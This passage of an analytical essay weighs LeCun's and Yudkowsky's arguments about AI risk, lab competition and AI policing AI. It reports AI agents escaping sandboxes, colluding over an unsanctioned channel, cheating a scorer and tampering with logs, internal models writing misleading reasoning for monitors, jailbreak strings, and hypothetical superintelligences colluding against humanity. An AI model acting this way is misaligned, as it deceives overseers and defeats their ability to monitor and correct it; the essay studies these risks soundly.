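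Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of ten generations of AI has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw that its developers don't detect before release. The chance that all ten avoid such a flaw is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one is about 65%. Gradual progress doesn't prevent such flaws, and the important question is whether people would survive one.

If people can survive a flaw in any of the first eight generations but not in the last two, the chance of disaster is about 19%. If LeCun is right that people learn as they go, the chance of a flaw should fall. If it halves each generation, it is only about 0.04% by the ninth, and the chance of disaster falls to about one in 1,700. The speed of takeoff is the same in both cases. The difference is whether what people learn from weaker AIs still works on the stronger ones.

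Warnings are useful only if people respond to them. LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree much more about whether people would respond than about whether progress comes in steps. A commenter on LessWrong, discussing their 2023 exchange, suggested that the main dispute was about "how much warning we get in advance" and how reliably a company such as Meta would stop if it couldn't make its AI safe.

### The warnings of 2026

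In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in separate sandboxes communicated through an unsanctioned channel. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs.

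LeCun can fairly claim that this incident is how he expects early failures to go. There was no superintelligence, people discovered the failure, and outside investigators could reconstruct much of what the agents had done. It was a clear warning that came while the problem was still survivable.

LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable". He said that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity. He is probably right that a better sandbox would have stopped the agents, but flaws that are easy to prevent still happen. In Paris in 2023, he had reassured people by saying that developers weren't stupid enough to release powerful systems without testing them in sandboxes. Such testing is less reassuring if one of the world's leading AI companies can't build a sandbox that holds its own agents.

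LeCun also said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That fits the hacking better than the cheating, since it's hard to believe anyone asked them to tamper with logs. If he means that they were pursuing a high score by whatever means worked, he is describing Russell's coffee robot. Hinton had used almost the same description a few days earlier to explain his fears. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that an AI's main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give it, and that it might derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even with no bad actor involved.

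The incident also undercuts LeCun's 2019 claim to Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that systems trained in advance could not spontaneously deviate from what they had learned. That was a reasonable description of most AI at the time, but it doesn't describe agents that spend days inventing new ways to cheat.

How well correction works also depends on how much time people have. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade. He remains unimpressed by today's models, saying in Seoul that they mostly replay what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. But those are two of the skills AI researchers use most, so the exceptions count against his expectation that progress will stay slow.

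If AI does speed up its own development, it could still improve through many small steps, as LeCun expects, but there would be less time between steps to find out what went wrong. After the second Comet crash in 1954, the airline did not carry passengers on Comets again until 1958.

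## Does the argument need a secret project or a single AI?

LeCun told Fridman that "lots of different people" will build intelligent machines and that some will make theirs safe. In his view, news of any breakthrough will spread quickly, so nobody will get far ahead. He thinks that if one AI goes rogue, people can send the good ones after it, which he described as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI".

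This argument is separate from his point about turbojets. It could hold even if progress were very fast, as long as many groups progressed together.

### How fast do ideas spread?

LeCun gives two main reasons why nobody will stay ahead for long. Staff move between companies and take their knowledge with them, which he thinks explains much of Silicon Valley's success. Also, once people know something is possible, they have good reason to work out how to do it, even without the details. "You may be the second person to do it, but you'll do it", he told the Lex Fridman Podcast. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He said others reproduced it within three months.

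Three months looks too short. DeepMind published AlphaGo's method in January 2016, and the best rival programs, from Tencent and a Japanese team, took roughly another year to reach the level of top professionals. LeCun's colleagues at Facebook released their version of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, about five months after DeepMind described it. A year is still short, though, and his general point holds up well. Staff certainly move between labs. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic within about three years, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

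A short delay matters more when progress is fast. Suppose the second-best company is always six months behind the leader. If AI doubles the speed of research at both companies, those six months now contain a year of progress at the old pace. Something close to this seems to be happening. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). LeCun could be right about how quickly companies copy each other and still underestimate how far ahead the leader gets.

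He also told Fridman that he sees the concentration of power in a few companies' proprietary AI as "a much bigger danger than everything else". That is why he wants companies to release powerful models openly, so that anyone can run and modify them. The worry is reasonable, but it fits poorly with his confidence that there will always be plenty of good AIs to fight a bad one. If a few companies could end up controlling AI, people can't assume there will be many independent AIs and will have to work to make sure there are.

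### Yudkowsky agrees about copying

Yudkowsky also expects the ability to build dangerous AI to spread, which is one of his reasons for despair. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guesses that two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. If all the powerful groups hold back, he thinks they will gain some time, but weaker groups will eventually become able to destroy the world too.

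He concludes that the first group with a safe and powerful AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. His example is an AI that burns all the world's AI chips. He doesn't advocate this, and uses it only as a rough measure of how powerful the AI would have to be. He thinks an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop the other groups. He says a sponge is very safe, but building one "does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later". LeCun founded Facebook AI Research.

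In 2022, Yudkowsky's argument didn't require an AI project to be secret or to be the only one. He had moved far from the basement project of 2011. He still thinks one AI could be enough to kill everyone, and more developers would mean more chances for that to happen.

A made-up example illustrates what he and LeCun disagree about. Suppose six groups each have an independent 5% chance of building an AI that tries to take over. The chance that at least one does is about 26%, compared with 5% if there were only one group. But if the other groups' AIs can stop a rogue nine times out of ten, the chance that one gets through falls to about 3%, which is lower than with a single group and no AI police. Openness therefore makes people safer if the AI police stop more than about 83% of rogues, and puts them in more danger if they stop fewer.

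### "You just don't build it"

Taylor reports that LeCun, speaking in Paris, advised against building unsafe systems and said that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch. The advice is good for one developer, but LeCun expects many. If one stops, the others can carry on, so each developer achieves less by holding back as their number grows.

People inside the companies have made the same complaint. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to jointly slow automated AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter. If someone in his position doesn't think his company can easily slow down alone, LeCun's advice is harder to follow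 than it sounds.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further than most towards following it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. For now, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure on Anthropic to keep up with its rivals.

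Even the longer wait might not achieve much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays were small because researchers could keep working with the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse.

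Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he does want a law to bind everyone, since "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after his first call for a slowdown, there were no new laws. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

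There is some evidence that companies can hold back without being forced to. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei argues that competition can reward caution. He asks people who turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell those companies why, and says the companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race too.

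David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to follow the rules and small ones couldn't. He may be right about the cost, which is a reason to write the rules carefully. But without rules, only a company's own judgment stops it from building something unsafe, and a six-week delay is much less than deciding not to build it. In 2023, LeCun rejected regulations to slow AI development, so his position depends on that judgment being very good at every company that matters.

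### Can good AIs police the bad ones?

LeCun's example of AI policing is a spam filter. He told Fridman that if Vladimir Putin had an AI built to sway American voters, it would be talking to the voters' AI assistants instead of the voters, and those assistants would be at least as smart and would discard its messages.

Defending AIs might work quite well against propaganda. To protect people from a rogue superintelligence, though, they would have to be on people's side, be free of the rogue's faults, and be able to defend people about as well as the rogue could attack them.

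LeCun's argument requires only some AIs to be trustworthy, which is much easier than making all of them trustworthy. Amodei, who worries much more than LeCun, agrees that well-built AI will be one of the best defences against AI built carelessly or used maliciously. But people also have to know which AIs to trust. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Her sources are anonymous, and some think the problem is fixable. Until someone fixes it, using such a model to police the others would be risky, especially since it would need access to many computers.

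It is less clear whether different companies' AIs share the same faults. The companies use similar training methods, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests and can teach it to cheat if cheating earns a higher score. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He describes the agents in that attack as "sacrificing themselves for the success of the group", which is not how AIs meant to police one another should behave. But all of those agents came from one company, so the attack isn't evidence that an OpenAI agent would cover for one of Google's.

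In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues constructed strings of nonsense text that made small, freely available models answer requests they would normally refuse, then tried the same strings on models from large companies. The strings worked most of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are now very old, but the result suggests that companies' models can share some weaknesses without sharing all of them. That gives LeCun's view some support, provided that developers don't all copy the same model.

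Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences might work together even if their goals had nothing in common. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines an AI that secretly wants paperclips checking the designs of another that secretly wants staples. The second AI could promise half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through, and the checker could confirm the promise by reasoning about the other AI's code. People couldn't join the deal, because they can't reliably understand such code. He expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

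This is very speculative. Nobody knows whether AIs could verify each other's promises like this, and people could reward an AI for reporting the others. The objection is also weak against using today's models as police, since they are nowhere near that capable. But LeCun offers the AI police as an answer to fears about superintelligence, and the problem is serious in that case because adding more police may not help if they can make deals that people can't understand.

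Loyal AI police may fail to protect anyone from an equally smart bad AI if attacking is much easier than defending. LeCun said that the history of the world is a cat-and-mouse game in which every advance meets a countermeasure, but nuclear weapons are an exception. Eighty years after the first bomb, no country can reliably shoot down a large nuclear attack, and countries protect themselves mainly by threatening to strike back. Similarly, a virus can spread around the world before anyone has made enough vaccine.

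### What the laboratories keep to themselves

Computer security is a recent test of whether defenders can keep up and of how much AI companies can hide. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

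This was close to the best case for defence. People who wanted to fix the problem found it first, and replacement standards without these weaknesses already existed. But replacing cryptography takes time. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems in several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many hospitals and town councils will probably take longer, and attackers can target the slowest.

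*Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies are also restricting access to the research. They won't publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). There are good reasons for this, but it means that two companies and some officials knew about weaknesses in the internet's security before almost anyone else did. The AI industry seems to have kept this secret fairly well, at least for a while, although LeCun agreed in 2024 with Fridman's remark that the industry is bad at secrecy.

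Yet the case also supports LeCun. Two competitors made similar discoveries within months of each other, so neither was uniquely able to make them. Their announcements also told every other laboratory that there are weaknesses to find, which is how LeCun expects ideas to spread. The companies seem to expect this too, since they warn that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The secrecy extends beyond cryptography. According to Mills, both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones, and their staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That restriction might stop criminals from misusing the models, but it wouldn't stop the models from misbehaving. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

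Researchers worried about internal deployment, a company's use of AI models in its own work, well before these incidents. In 2025, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which warned that a company could use AI to speed up its own research while outsiders saw very little of it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published the same year, is a story along these lines. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses its best models internally while the public is months behind. OpenBrain is famous, and Chinese spies steal one of its models, so it has neither a hidden laboratory nor a monopoly. An older AI that monitors a newer one raises the alarm about it, much as LeCun would hope. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain continues anyway, and the American and Chinese AIs later make a deal with each other at humanity's expense. The scenario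 is fictional but coherent, and in that ending humanity loses even though people have copied the leader and used AIs to police other AIs.

In 2026, everyone knows which companies are building the most powerful AI. An Anthropic mathematician even used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis and then published the proof. The companies can hide only how capable their latest models are and how those models behave, and they probably can't hide this from their rivals for very long.

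But LeCun's argument also depends on people noticing and correcting mistakes, and copying does little to help with that. Two companies can have equally powerful models while outsiders know very little about what either model did in testing. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic has begun doing this. That access would give someone outside the company a chance to notice if a model misbehaved, though it wouldn't help a rival copy the model.
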